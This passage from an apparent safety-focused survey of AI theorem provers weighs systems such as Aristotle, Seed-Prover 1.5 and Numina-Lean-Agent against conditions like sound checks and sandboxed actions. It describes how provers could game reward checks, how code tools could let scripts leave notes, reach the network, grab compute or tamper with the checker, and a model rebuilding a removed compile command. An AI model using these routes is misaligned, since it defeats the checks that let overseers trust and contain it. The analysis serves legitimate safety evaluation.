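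Harmonic used code execution before any proof began. *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) points out that all five non-geometry problems ask contestants to determine something, such as the smallest constant with some property. As in 2024, the Lean statements needed the answers first, so Harmonic generated candidates using a language model with "basic mathematical programming tools". In *Harmonic*, a forum thread for Lean users opened by Meiburg (2025), one of Aristotle's developers, the company's chief executive explained that this system was separate from the prover, which received its final answer but none of its reasoning. He declined to say more about how it worked.

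To scale the system up, Harmonic used a search model with more than 200 billion parameters (over 65 times as many as AlphaProof's), ran many copies of the lemma loop in parallel, and let individual copies go through several revisions. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* reports that, for a while during the olympiad, nearly 500,000 processors were running Lean at the same time. That count excludes the specialised chips that run the model, and Harmonic hasn't published a total cost. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked in Meiburg's thread how long the process took, and nobody answered. She later wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the systems producing formal proofs had needed days. She also quoted the olympiad's president, who said that the organisation couldn't validate the AI systems' methods, their computing or the extent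 of human involvement.

The gold medal doesn't show that Aristotle was a stronger prover than AlphaProof. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team. He rated the five problems Aristotle solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The 2025 contest had no problem of that difficulty, so Aristotle had no chance to match that result.

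### A sound check, with exceptions

Harmonic counts a Lean problem as solved only if a complete proof passes a final run through Lean, which checks for kernel errors and lists the axioms that the proof uses. Harmonic announced in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that the proofs "did not require human checking", though Lean users in Meiburg's thread did check some of them.

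They were concerned about `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a yes-or-no question by compiling a program and running it. The kernel accepts the program's output through an extra axiom, so the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Meiburg counted one use in the proof of the third problem, to confirm that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times. The two proofs of the fourth problem had four and eleven uses. Another user reviewed them by hand and thought they were correct, but found it "scary" that two of the calls would trigger runtime errors and relied on the default values Lean substitutes when that happens.

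Joseph Myers, who had helped mark AlphaProof's proofs in 2024, argued that a proof with this dependency needs human review and therefore counts only as an informal solution. He said the same of geometry solutions that rely on a diagram to determine how the points are arranged, as AlphaGeometry's did in 2024. Harmonic's chief executive defended `native_decide` as a powerful tactic in which his team rarely found errors, and said that Aristotle could do without it with little loss of performance.

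Nobody in the thread found a false step, so this is no evidence that Aristotle cheated. But the reward depended on more software than the kernel alone, which gives a prover under strong pressure to find proofs more places to stumble on a flaw. Models also supplied the answers in the theorem statements, which creates another way to cheat. If the answer to "find the smallest constant" may be any Lean expression, a system could supply "the smallest constant with this property", and the proof would be trivial. The third problem's answer was 4, which leaves no room for this trick, but a developer who automated the whole process would have to guard against it.

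### A budget that grows with demand

The cluster of machines running Lean adjusted its size automatically. Each minute, a script compared the number of waiting requests with the number completed over the previous minute. If at least as many were waiting as had been completed, the script raised the cluster's minimum size by enough to clear the queue in about five minutes.

If ten machines complete 1,000 requests a minute while 5,000 wait, clearing the queue in five minutes means handling 1,000 waiting requests a minute on top of the expected 1,000 new ones. That takes twenty machines, so the cluster doubles without anyone having to decide that the problem is worth more computing.

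This weakens the condition of a fixed budget, though only mildly. The search program sends the requests, and the model influences their number only indirectly, for example by writing slow tactics or splitting a goal into many parts. Extra machines allow more attempts if the search has a deadline, but if it is limited to a number of steps, they only make those steps finish sooner. Nothing suggests that Aristotle learned to use this influence, but the example shows that a prover can come to control some of its computing power through ordinary engineering, without anyone giving it a tool for the purpose.

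Test-time training similarly weakens the condition of a bounded run. Harmonic doesn't have to keep the retrained model for the next olympiad problem, and doesn't report whether it does. But within one problem, early attempts change the network that makes later ones, so the model that finds the proof is not the one Harmonic could have tested beforehand. The retrained model can still act only by writing Lean code, because the search accepts nothing else. Its disposition could change, but a worrying change is unlikely during a few days' work on an olympiad problem, since the training data consist of attempts at proofs. There would be less reason for confidence in longer runs with more kinds of action.

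### Whether the action space is still narrow

In the inner search, every action is Lean code, and the processors that run it keep no record between requests. But `native_decide` runs compiled code, and although the service has safeguards against errors and timeouts, Harmonic doesn't describe a filter for commands that read files or start programs. The condition of closed actions therefore holds for the search only as far as the machines running Lean are isolated.

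The outer loop adds a lot of free-form text. In the earlier model of a prover, a step changes the proof state *s* and leaves the rest of the world *w* to develop on its own, as *U*(*w*). Writing an English proof fits this model if *s* includes the drafts and lists of lemmas, since a draft affects only what the search attempts next. The inputs, which are the theorem, Aristotle's own drafts, and Lean's messages, also remain mathematical. So the outer loop greatly broadens Aristotle's reasoning but hardly expands the actions it can take.

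Running code is different, because a program can act on the computer that runs it. For the model that finds answers, the rest of the world develops as *U*(*w*, *a*), where the program *a* can affect whatever the sandbox lets it reach. Passing only the final answer to the prover protects the proof from bad reasoning, since a wrong answer produces a false statement that the prover can't prove. It doesn't reduce the program's effect on the world, because the program has already run by then.

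Limiting the proof search doesn't limit the rest of the system, which can do whatever its least restricted part can do. For the 2025 Aristotle this may still have been very little. A model that runs arithmetic in a sealed sandbox and returns a number is almost as harmless as one that writes tactics. But the case for its safety then depends on the quality of a sandbox that Harmonic hasn't described, rather than on a list of permitted tactics that anyone can inspect.

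Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* presents the same architecture as suitable for writing code and for engineering tasks. The company's 2026 product, Aristotle Agent, works on whole code repositories.

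## Seed-Prover 1.5: library search and Python as trained tools

Harmonic let one model run code and passed only its final answer to the prover. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gave both jobs to a single language model. Seed-Prover 1.5, which appeared in December 2025, can check a lemma in Lean, search Mathlib or run a Python program at any point in a proof. ByteDance used reinforcement learning to teach it when to do each. The previous version, released five months earlier, could only write Lean.

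### Seed-Prover 1.0: lemmas and revisions

Seed-Prover 1.0 writes whole proofs, so a single error could waste all the work. To prevent this, Chen, Gu and colleagues trained the model to write lemmas before the main theorem (*Seed-Prover*, 2025). To prove 1 + 2 = 3, for example, the model would first prove the lemmas 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, then combine them. Lean checks each lemma separately, so the software can keep the ones that pass even if the theorem fails.

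After a failure, the model receives Lean's error messages, the lemmas it has proved and its own summary of the attempt, and writes a new version. These revisions save a lot of computing. In the lightest setting, which allows 64 to 256 attempts per problem including revisions, Seed-Prover proved the second problem of the 2022 olympiad. Without revisions, it needed a budget of 8,192 attempts.

For the hardest problems, the model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures. If the problem concerns an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function never takes the same value twice. The prover tries to prove or disprove every conjecture, and after a few days it has several thousand proved facts to build on. Chen and colleagues found that the facts it had the most trouble proving were often the crucial ones.

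At the 2025 olympiad, ByteDance solved four problems by the deadline, one of them with a separate geometry program, and a fifth afterwards. Seed-Prover also solved 331 of the 657 problems then in PutnamBench, the standard collection of Putnam problems in Lean. Like Aristotle's proof search, this version can act only by submitting text to Lean.

### Three tools and an allowance

Seed-Prover 1.5 sends Lean one lemma at a time instead of a whole proof. If the lemma compiles, the harness stores it, and later lemmas can cite it by name.

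Storing lemmas saves space in the model's context. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas of 500 tokens each. A model that resends everything whenever it adds a lemma writes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27,500 tokens, compared with 5,000 if it sends each lemma once. Seed-Prover 1.5 may use at most 64,000 tokens per attempt, so resending would use more than 40% of that limit even if the model made no mistakes.

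The search tool covers one fixed version of Mathlib. It converts the query and every library entry into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then returns the entries closest to the query. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a similar tool, in which the model has to prove that 21*n* + 4 and 14*n* + 3 never have a common factor above 1. Its search returns a lemma stating that if *yb* = *xa* + 1, then *x* and *y* have no common factor above 1. With *x* = 21*n* + 4, *y* = 14*n* + 3, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, both sides of the equation equal 42*n* + 9, so the lemma proves the theorem.

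Python is for numerical experiments, such as testing a conjecture on small cases before trying to prove it. The model can call the three tools in any order. An attempt ends when Lean verifies the theorem or when the model reaches 28 tool calls or the token limit.

### What the training taught

ByteDance first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool calls, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. To choose the problems for this second stage, ByteDance ran the partly trained model on a large collection and discarded the problems it solved easily and those it never solved. The reward was 1 for a verified proof and −1 for anything else.

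Over about 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's success rate on the practice problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10, and the average length of an attempt fell from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The model kept improving on 200 PutnamBench problems that ByteDance used to monitor progress, so it wasn't just memorizing the practice set. Attempts longer than 32,000 tokens still failed more often than they succeeded.

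Tool calls fell even though the reward doesn't penalize them. A proof that took 28 calls scored the same as one that took two. The most likely cause is the limit on calls and tokens, since an attempt that runs out of either scores −1. The model can't raise that limit, but it apparently learned to use less of it. ByteDance's explanation, that the model learned to avoid redundant trial and error, is compatible with this. The behavior is harmless here, but it shows that training on proofs alone can teach a model to manage a scarce resource.

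In the earlier decision process, a search has no value because the ideal prover considers every tactic, including those that cite obscure theorems. A real prover doesn't know all of Mathlib, so a search can help. Suppose it has six calls left and each attempt at a lemma has a 5% chance of success. Using all six calls on attempts gives it a 26% chance of proving the lemma. If it uses one call on a search that raises the chance per attempt to 8%, the remaining five give it a 34% chance. The search is worth making if it raises the chance per attempt above about 6%.

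So a good prover should search more in areas it has learned less well, and Seed-Prover 1.5 did. It averaged about ten searches per attempt on FATE-H, a set of 100 roughly graduate-level algebra problems that rely heavily on Mathlib, but only one or two on Putnam problems. During training, the average stayed below three.

Later versions of the model solved more problems while searching less. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, ByteDance's team suggests that the model had learned what it used to look up. That is plausible, but the model may also have learned to recognise when a search wouldn't help, and the team reports no test that distinguishes the two explanations. It also reports no run without search or without Python, so the results don't show how much either tool contributed. It gives no figures for how often the model ran Python.

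### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

For hard theorems, ByteDance uses two other models alongside the prover. One writes a proof in ordinary language. The other, called the sketch model, turns that proof into a Lean file in which the main theorem follows from several lemmas, each with `sorry` in place of its proof.

The paper includes a sketch for a 1999 Putnam problem, which asks for a proof that every polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. The first lemma deals with the zero polynomial. The second states that any other such polynomial *p* equals *h*²*q*, where *q* is always positive, and the third states that *q* is a sum of two squares, *f*₁² + *f*₂². Then *p* = (*hf*₁)² + (*hf*₂)², and two small lemmas cover this step and the exact form Lean requires. Most of the difficulty is in the third lemma, which the prover can now work on separately.

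Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but not that the lemmas are true or any easier than the theorem. The sketch model therefore needed a different reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N_{\text{lemmas}}\ge 3,\ S_{\text{FL}}\ge 0 \text{ and } S_{\text{NL}}\ge 0.7\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*N*<sub>lemmas</sub> is the number of lemmas, *S*<sub>FL</sub> is the result of Lean's check of the sketch, and *S*<sub>NL</sub> is a quality score from a language model. Before that model assigns a score, the ordinary-language prover examines every lemma, and if it finds a false one, *S*<sub>NL</sub> becomes −1. Some lemmas are true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean, which defines division by zero as zero, for example, so the instructions list conventions like this one.

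This reward doesn't meet the condition of a sound check, because a bad sketch can still score well with the judge. The judge's instructions include a warning about one such case, a sketch that contains a lemma identical to the theorem and "proves" the theorem by citing it. Lean accepts such a file, but the system is no closer to a proof. The instructions also weight the judge's two criteria equally in one place and 40 to 60 in another, an inconsistency that a kernel doesn't allow. As with Aristotle's lemmas, however, a bad sketch only wastes time.

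The whole system then works recursively:

1. The sketch model splits the theorem into lemmas.
2. The prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma, with up to nine attempts.
3. If it disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch.
4. If it can do neither, the system writes an ordinary-language proof of that lemma and splits it in turn.

This continues until Lean has verified every lemma or the splitting reaches a maximum depth, normally four levels. On PutnamBench, ByteDance restarted unfinished problems, keeping the lemmas already proved, which extended the maximum depth to eight.

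The limit of 28 calls applies to a single attempt, so nine attempts allow 252 calls per lemma. If every sketch had three lemmas and the prover failed on all but the deepest, four levels would contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 lemmas and allow about 30,000 calls. A failed lemma therefore gets more compute than one the prover solves at once. The total is still capped, because ByteDance sets the maximum depth and the prover can't change it. Training also gave the prover no reason to fail on purpose, because it scored each attempt separately and counted a failure as −1.

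### Scores, and how quickly others passed them

With 64 attempts per problem and no sketches, the prover solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, 57 of the 100 in FATE-H and 10 of the 100 in FATE-X, a harder set at the level of doctoral exams or beyond. The whole system solved 580 PutnamBench problems (88%), 80 in FATE-H and 33 in FATE-X. For each problem, it used the equivalent of about ten days on one H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It found most of the Putnam proofs within a few hours, but the last took 53 hours.

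ByteDance also tested the system on the 2025 Putnam, held that December, too late for its problems to have been in the training data. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours, using up to 40 H20-days on each. A problem that used all 40 would need more than a hundred chips running for the whole nine hours.

The year before Seed-Prover 1.0, Tsoukalas (2024), one of the benchmark's creators, reported that all the methods his team tried had together solved one Lean problem. By the month ByteDance published its 88% score, the American company Logical Intelligence had a higher one. Its page *Aleph prover* (2025) lists the company's prover, Aleph, at 637 of 672 problems on 22 December, and the next edition, *Aleph prover* (2026), lists it at 668 on 6 January.

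Logical Intelligence (2026) repeated the figure of 668 in a press release that May. The company claimed there that the best provers had solved under 2% of PutnamBench as recently as the previous summer, although Seed-Prover had solved half of it in July 2025. It also gave Seed-Prover 1.5 a score of 86%, presumably by dividing the 580 solved problems by the benchmark's current total of 672. By late August, the company had reported a complete score.

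In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) solved 670 problems with a general-purpose model in a simple loop, and they regard the other two as unsolvable.

| Date | System | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All methods tested by Tsoukalas's team | 1 of 640 |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.0 | 331 of 657 |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 359 of 660 |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5, whole system | 580 of 660 |
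| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 |
| October 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 |

Part of Aleph's lead came from reading the English versions of the problems. It found 28 formal statements that didn't match the English and proposed corrections, which the company's staff checked by hand and the benchmark's maintainers accepted. It also worked for a long time on some problems, and the slowest proof took over 69 hours. The most expensive proof cost $1,469, and one problem needed 37,061 checks by Lean.

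PutnamBench no longer distinguishes the best provers, but FATE-X still does, and scores on it have risen a lot since December 2025. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 33 FATE-X problems, while Moalla and colleagues solved 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

On the 2025 Putnam, other systems solved all twelve problems but took longer than the contest. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists eight solutions by the end of the competition and four more in the following days. *LEAP* (2026) gives total running times for three such systems: 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for Axiom's prover and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. Seed-Prover 1.5's times for its eleven problems add up to 2,160 minutes. The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware and in different numbers of parallel copies.

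Tools like Seed-Prover 1.5's have since become standard. Epoch AI describes a newer benchmark, ProofBench, that gives every model Mathlib search and code execution for up to 40 turns per problem.

### What an index and an interpreter can reach

Library search barely weakens the argument for a prover's safety. In the decision process described earlier, if the proof state includes everything the model has read, a search adds text to that state and has no effect on the rest of the world. The index is a fixed copy of Mathlib, so the model can't alter it, and it returns only definitions and theorems, so the inputs remain mathematical. A query could carry a message out only if an outside company ran the index, which a developer can avoid by hosting a copy. Searching the live web would weaken the argument more, because other people write the pages and operate the servers.

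Python can undermine all five conditions, depending on what its sandbox allows. With a network connection, a script could send messages and download text unrelated to mathematics. If files survive from one run to the next, the model can leave notes for later runs. If the script can start processes on other machines, the model can use more compute than it was allotted. And if the script runs on the machine that checks the proofs, it might tamper with the check, which would be one way to cheat in training.

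*Seed-Prover 1.5* describes the tool only as an interface that lets the model write and run Python scripts, and doesn't mention a sandbox, a network policy or a limit on running time. Chen and colleagues had earlier described the software that connects their model to Lean, which stops processes that use too much memory and isolates requests from one another so that it can serve thousands at once. Those measures apply to Lean, not Python, and are meant to keep a busy service running. ByteDance probably ran the half-trained model's scripts with some isolation, since a single runaway program could disrupt the training, but isolation that keeps a service stable may still leave the network open.

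Other teams have given more detail. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a test on 32 randomly chosen Putnam problems with all internet access disabled, so that the models could not find existing proofs. Although meant to keep the test fair, this also cut the models off from most of the outside world.

Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Numina Fuse*, faced the security problem directly because their system runs agents on a shared server that holds other people's projects. They found that the agent software's permission settings weren't enough because some built-in tools bypassed them, and they note that building a Lean file can run arbitrary code. As a last line of defence, they therefore run each agent's process in a jail enforced by the operating system.

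Python gives a prover no new power in principle if its Lean code runs unfiltered, but in practice it makes a considerable difference. Language models have seen far more Python than Lean, and the training encourages them to write scripts, so a script that does something improper would look much like any other, while a Lean proof that opens a network connection would stand out to anyone who read it. Still, a developer who has isolated Lean properly can run Python behind the same barrier at little extra risk.

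ByteDance reports no misuse of Python by Seed-Prover 1.5, but it doesn't report having looked for any. Even careful teams can leave opportunities for misuse. When Asher and colleagues compared seven models on 52 lemmas that people or agents had already proved, the models could still reach the original proofs on disk through the command line. Between three and eight of each model's solutions were identical to an original, but copying is unlikely because these were all one to three lines long and several models found most of them.

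### Whether a narrow prover forgets how to use tools

A developer who distrusts sandboxes might prefer a prover that doesn't know how to call tools. Intensive training on Lean seems to produce one without any special effort. Chung and colleagues, at Princeton, Amazon and the University of Illinois, tested Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover that its developers made by training Alibaba's general model Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. They used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model can write correct requests to tools such as weather services, databases and file systems. Qwen3-32B scored 85.7%, and the specialised prover scored 5.4%. A further round of reinforcement learning on Lean problems raised the prover's score to 18.4%.

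The researchers then tried to restore tool use with examples from Lean alone. Neither model could produce good examples by itself, since Qwen3-32B's proofs compiled less than 1% of the time and Goedel-Prover didn't search. So they had Qwen3-32B search Mathlib, kept its reasoning and searches, discarded its proof, and had Goedel-Prover write a new one from the search results. They kept only the roughly 18,000 cases where the new proof compiled and used a theorem from the search, then trained the prover on 100, 1,000 or all of them. The table gives results for the version of the prover without the extra reinforcement learning.

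| Model | Correct tool requests | Correctly makes no request when no tool fits | University-level theorems proved (of 186) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.7% | 80.0% | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.4% | 95.8% | 40 |
| with 100 examples | 78.4% | 21.7% | 48 |
| with 1,000 examples | 78.2% | 36.3% | 52 |
| with 18,000 examples | 75.3% | 49.2% | 52 |

Training on 100 examples of searching a mathematics library restored most of the model's ability to use weather services and databases. The paper's headline figure of 83.8% covers half of the benchmark, on which Qwen3-32B scored 89.4%. The searches also helped with proofs. Of the 48 theorems the model proved after training on 100 examples, 36 relied on at least one library result, such as Wilson's theorem about prime numbers, that the original prover had not mentioned in any attempt. The effect was small on easier competition problems, where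 the score fell by two percentage points with 100 examples.

Chung and colleagues conclude that the specialised training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. The quick recovery supports them, since 100 examples about Lean couldn't teach a model general tool use from scratch. But the result is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers favoured examples with varied searches and heavy use of the results, and the model went through them 128 times. The searches also came from Qwen3-32B, so the prover was learning to imitate the model it had started from.

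The researchers also emphasise that the recovery carried over from XML in training to JSON in the test. But according to the instructions in their appendix, each training call is a JSON object between two XML tags, so the formats overlap. Without a comparison run on 100 ordinary conversations, it is hard to say how much of the recovery depended on tool calls. The study also tests only single requests, not long tasks, and only one family of models.

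The finding matters for the safety argument because a prover's inability to call tools outside mathematics may not last. A developer who adds library search to a narrow prover only to improve its proofs may also restore its ability to operate unrelated software. ByteDance did something similar when it built Seed-Prover 1.5 on a model it had trained for Lean, and it hasn't published any test of that model with tools from outside mathematics. The prover can still use only the tools its harness provides, so the recovered ability is harmless until someone connects non-mathematical tools.

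The recovered model also called tools when it shouldn't have. When none of the available tools suited the request, it correctly made no call only 21.7% of the time, compared with 80% for Qwen3-32B. All of its training examples included a search, and the researchers think this taught it to call a tool whenever it had one. Seed-Prover 1.5's training may well have discouraged unnecessary calls, since each one used up part of a limited allowance.

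## General coding agents given Lean tools, and a prover with as few tools as possible

By early 2026 a developer could build a strong prover without training a model. ByteDance had used reinforcement learning to teach Seed-Prover 1.5 to use its three tools, but an off-the-shelf language model could do much of the same work once a harness connected it to Lean. One team attached Lean tools to a complete coding agent, while another looked for the smallest harness that could still prove hard theorems. Both used Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.5, so any difference in what the two systems could do to the outside world came from the harness.

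### Lean tools on top of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. It can read, search and edit files, and it can use the web. It can run commands in a shell, the command line from which a user can start any program on the computer. It can also start subagents, further instances of the model that each work on part of a task. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, attached a set of mathematical tools to it:

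- *Lean feedback.* The agent can ask for the proof state at any point in a file or for Lean's error messages. It can also run a separate piece of code, or try several tactics at the same point and compare the results.
- *Theorem search.* One tool searches the files of the current project. Loogle searches Mathlib but is strict about how the agent phrases a query. LeanDex, which the team built, accepts a question in ordinary language and uses an agent of its own to find theorems that answer it.
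- *An informal prover.* One instance of Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof in English and another looks for mistakes. They go back and forth up to 20 times, and a proof counts as finished only when three separate checks find nothing wrong.
- *A discussion partner.* When the agent gets stuck, it can put a question to other language models.

The agent chooses which tool to use and when. With internet search turned off so it couldn't look up solutions, it proved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5 and two more than Aristotle. The team allowed about $50 for most problems, $300 for one hard problem and $1,000 for the hardest, or roughly $1,800 in total.

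The agent solved eleven problems with the informal prover and four without it. Opus 4.5 could apparently turn many arguments into Lean that it couldn't find itself. The team also compared two ways of running the informal prover on a single problem, with the same number of calls. The agent finished the Lean proof in five rounds when Gemini revised one proof in response to criticism, but still had no Lean proof after ten rounds when Gemini wrote a new proof each time. One problem is weak evidence, but the result agrees with what other teams found about feedback.

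The twelfth problem asks which pattern of rises and falls the most permutations share. The agent kept getting stuck on the central lemma, and the team suspected that its context had grown too long for it to follow instructions well. They handed the lemma to a subagent, which asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a hint, tried to formalize it, and repeated this until it succeeded. The problem took 34 hours, more than half the running time for all twelve problems. The subagent had a fresh context, hints from a different model and a far larger budget than usual, so it is hard to tell which change led to the proof.

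Liu and colleagues also used the agent on research mathematics. One of them worked with a Lean expert and the agent to formalize a paper he had recently written on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of results in analysis. In under two weeks of intermittent work they produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean, and the agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. They worked from a blueprint, a document that lists the definitions and lemmas a proof needs and how they depend on one another, and the agent revised it whenever Lean exposed a bad step.

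The agent also revised statements. One lemma, which covered the degenerate case of a zero-dimensional space, was false as written. The agent added the assumption that a certain number β is zero, explained why in a comment, and carried on. Liu and colleagues present this as an ability that earlier provers lacked, and a mathematician would do the same. The change is safe in an intermediate lemma because any proof that uses the lemma must now establish the extra assumption. No later proof provides this check on the final theorem, so a developer has to prevent the agent from changing that statement.

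Measured against the five conditions, this system is very different from AlphaProof. An agent with a shell can change whatever its account on the computer allows, and Liu and colleagues don't describe a sandbox. (Permission settings alone wouldn't be enough, as the developers of Numina Fuse found.) The system also isn't closed, even with internet search switched off, because the informal prover and the discussion partner send text to models on other companies' machines and read the replies. The messages concern mathematics because that is what the agent is working on, but nothing in the design the team describes would stop it from writing about something else. Each message also uses computing power beyond the agent's own, in amounts that the agent largely decides. The dollar budgets limit this loosely, since the team calls them approximate.

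### A proposer, a checker and a page of notes

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, started with a bare model and added one component at a time to see what each was worth. Their prover, AxProverBase, works in a fixed loop:

1. The model receives the theorem and the file that contains it. It may make one round of searches, in Mathlib or on the web, and then writes a proof.
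2. The harness compiles the proof. If it fails, the harness returns Lean's error messages. If the proof contains `sorry`, the harness returns the goal that remains at that point, so the model can use the placeholder to ask what is left to prove.
3. If the proof compiles with nothing missing, another instance of the model checks that the theorem's statement is unchanged and looks for tricks.
4. After a failure, the model updates a short page of notes on what it has learned, and the loop starts again, up to 50 times.

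The model can't run a command or edit a file, and it doesn't choose when to compile. The harness does all of this.

Requena and colleagues print a complete run on a small problem. In ordinary arithmetic *ab* = *ba*, but this fails in some systems, such as matrices. The theorem says that if *ab* = −*ba*, then (*a* + *b*)² and (*a* − *b*)² both equal *a*² + *b*². For the first square,

$$(a+b)^2=a^2+ab+ba+b^2=a^2+b^2$$

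because *ab* and *ba* cancel. The model saw this at once, but its first proof used `ring`, a tactic that rearranges algebra on the assumption that *ab* = *ba*. Lean reported that the tactic had made no progress, and that the next step had failed because *ab* + *ba* appeared nowhere in the goal. The model wrote in its notes that `ring` doesn't work here and that it had to expand the squares by hand. Its second proof did so and compiled. It had also searched Mathlib four times along the way, and most of the results were about polynomials, power series and strings of bits.

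The ranking was the same on 100 randomly chosen Putnam problems. Returning Lean's errors to the model produced the largest gain, followed by notes and then search. A bare model that wrote 20 separate proofs of each problem solved about 5% of the problems. Notes worked better than showing the model its last five attempts in full, with 7% more theorems proved at 20% lower cost. The full system made 53% fewer references to nonexistent theorems than the version with only feedback, but the model could usually recover from such mistakes by reading the error. Since the team added library search and web search together, the results don't show what either contributes alone.

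The table compares the finished agent with other provers. Seed-Prover 1.5 appears twice, once with its trained prover alone and once with the models that split theorems into lemmas.

| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 64 to 184 attempts | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| AxProverBase, one run of up to 50 rounds | 54.7% | 66% | 24% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone, 64 attempts | 54.4% | 57% | 10% |
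| Seed-Prover 1.5, whole system | 87.9% | 80% | 33% |

A general model in a simple loop therefore matched ByteDance's specially trained prover on competition problems and beat it on graduate algebra. It cost an average of $12.60 per problem, counting failures, across these benchmarks and two others. Hilbert, a more elaborate system that also splits theorems into lemmas, scored 55.9% on PutnamBench in one run, but needed about a hundred times as many tokens to reach the minimal agent's score.

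Some of this success is due to the model. In the same loop, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Google's Gemini 3 models, which kept trying to load parts of Mathlib that no longer exist under those names. Such errors accounted for 56% of the failed attempts by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.4% of those by Opus 4.5. Web search may also have helped, since English solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. Requena and colleagues say they allowed it because the main bottleneck is writing Lean that compiles, not finding the argument. The Numina results suggest otherwise for new problems, where the same model solved four of twelve until Gemini supplied arguments. Still, search improved the results only slightly, which suggests that few of the minimal agent's proofs depended on looking up a solution.

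Web search also makes the agent less closed than one might expect of an agent with only two tools, because it sends text the model chooses to an outside company and returns pages that anyone could have written. Without web search, the agent would come close to meeting the condition of mathematical inputs, but closed actions would still depend on isolating the machine that compiles the proofs.

### A closed workspace for longer proofs

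Putnam problems need little new theory, whereas research mathematics often requires definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether agents can write them, using 341 theorems from 24 advanced textbooks and lecture notes, mostly from MIT courses. For each theorem, the agent receives the formal statement and the textbook's proof, and has to build whatever is missing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the most, 281, and its typical proof was about 300 lines long, nearly all of them in supporting lemmas and definitions.

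The agent has file tools, a scratch space for running Lean code, Loogle, a command that compiles the whole solution, and a form for reporting the outcome. It has no shell. Its tools run in a sandbox without a network connection and can write only to the problem's folder. A run may cost up to $200. When it ends, the harness copies the agent's proof files into a fresh workspace for grading and discards everything else.

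The folder changes what the condition of closed actions means. In the earlier model of a prover, a tactic *a* changed the proof state *s* and had no effect on the rest of the world *w*. Let *f* stand for the folder. One step now does this:

$$(s,\,f,\,w)\;\longrightarrow\;(T(s,f,a),\;F(f,a),\;U(w))$$

The agent can write programs, notes and drafts in *f*, but *a* still doesn't appear in *U*. The condition still holds if we count the folder as part of the proof state, but it now depends on the sandbox, as it did for the model that found Aristotle's answers.

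Arnal and colleagues tested how much each tool matters by removing tools and comparing results on a fixed set of 72 problems. In the table, Sol is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini is Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Tools available | Solved by Sol | Solved by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No scratch runs | 45 | 36 |
| No Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| No compile command | 39 | 24 |
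| Neither scratch runs nor compile command | 4 | 1 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

Removing Loogle made almost no difference, because the models searched through files instead. Removing one of the two ways of running Lean hurt Sol little, because it could use the other, but Gemini did much worse without the compile command. When both were removed, performance collapsed. In a separate test on the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, the models received everything in one message and could answer only once. Sol solved 6 of these tasks, compared with 163 when it could use its tools.

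In the run without the compile command, Sol rebuilt the command on 26 of the 72 problems by using Lean code in the scratch space to start the same compilation. Arnal and colleagues mention this as a reason to interpret their table cautiously, since removing a tool doesn't necessarily remove the ability. Sol broke no rule that they describe, and it stayed inside the sandbox. But although the developers had left out a general shell, the model could still start a program that nobody had given it a tool for. So when one of an agent's tools runs code, a list of its tools doesn't fully describe what it can do.

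### Long conversations and early surrender

When a run approaches the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, the harness asks the same model to summarise the conversation, then replaces the conversation with the summary and leaves the files unchanged. This process, called compaction, mattered a great deal to some models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 79 tasks before its first compaction and 180 by the end, whereas Astra finished all its successful proofs without compaction. Like the minimal agent's notes, the summary carries information forward only within a run, so the condition of a bounded run still holds. However, the model's own summary steers the rest of the run, and a person who wants to know why the agent changed course has to read the discarded conversation as well.

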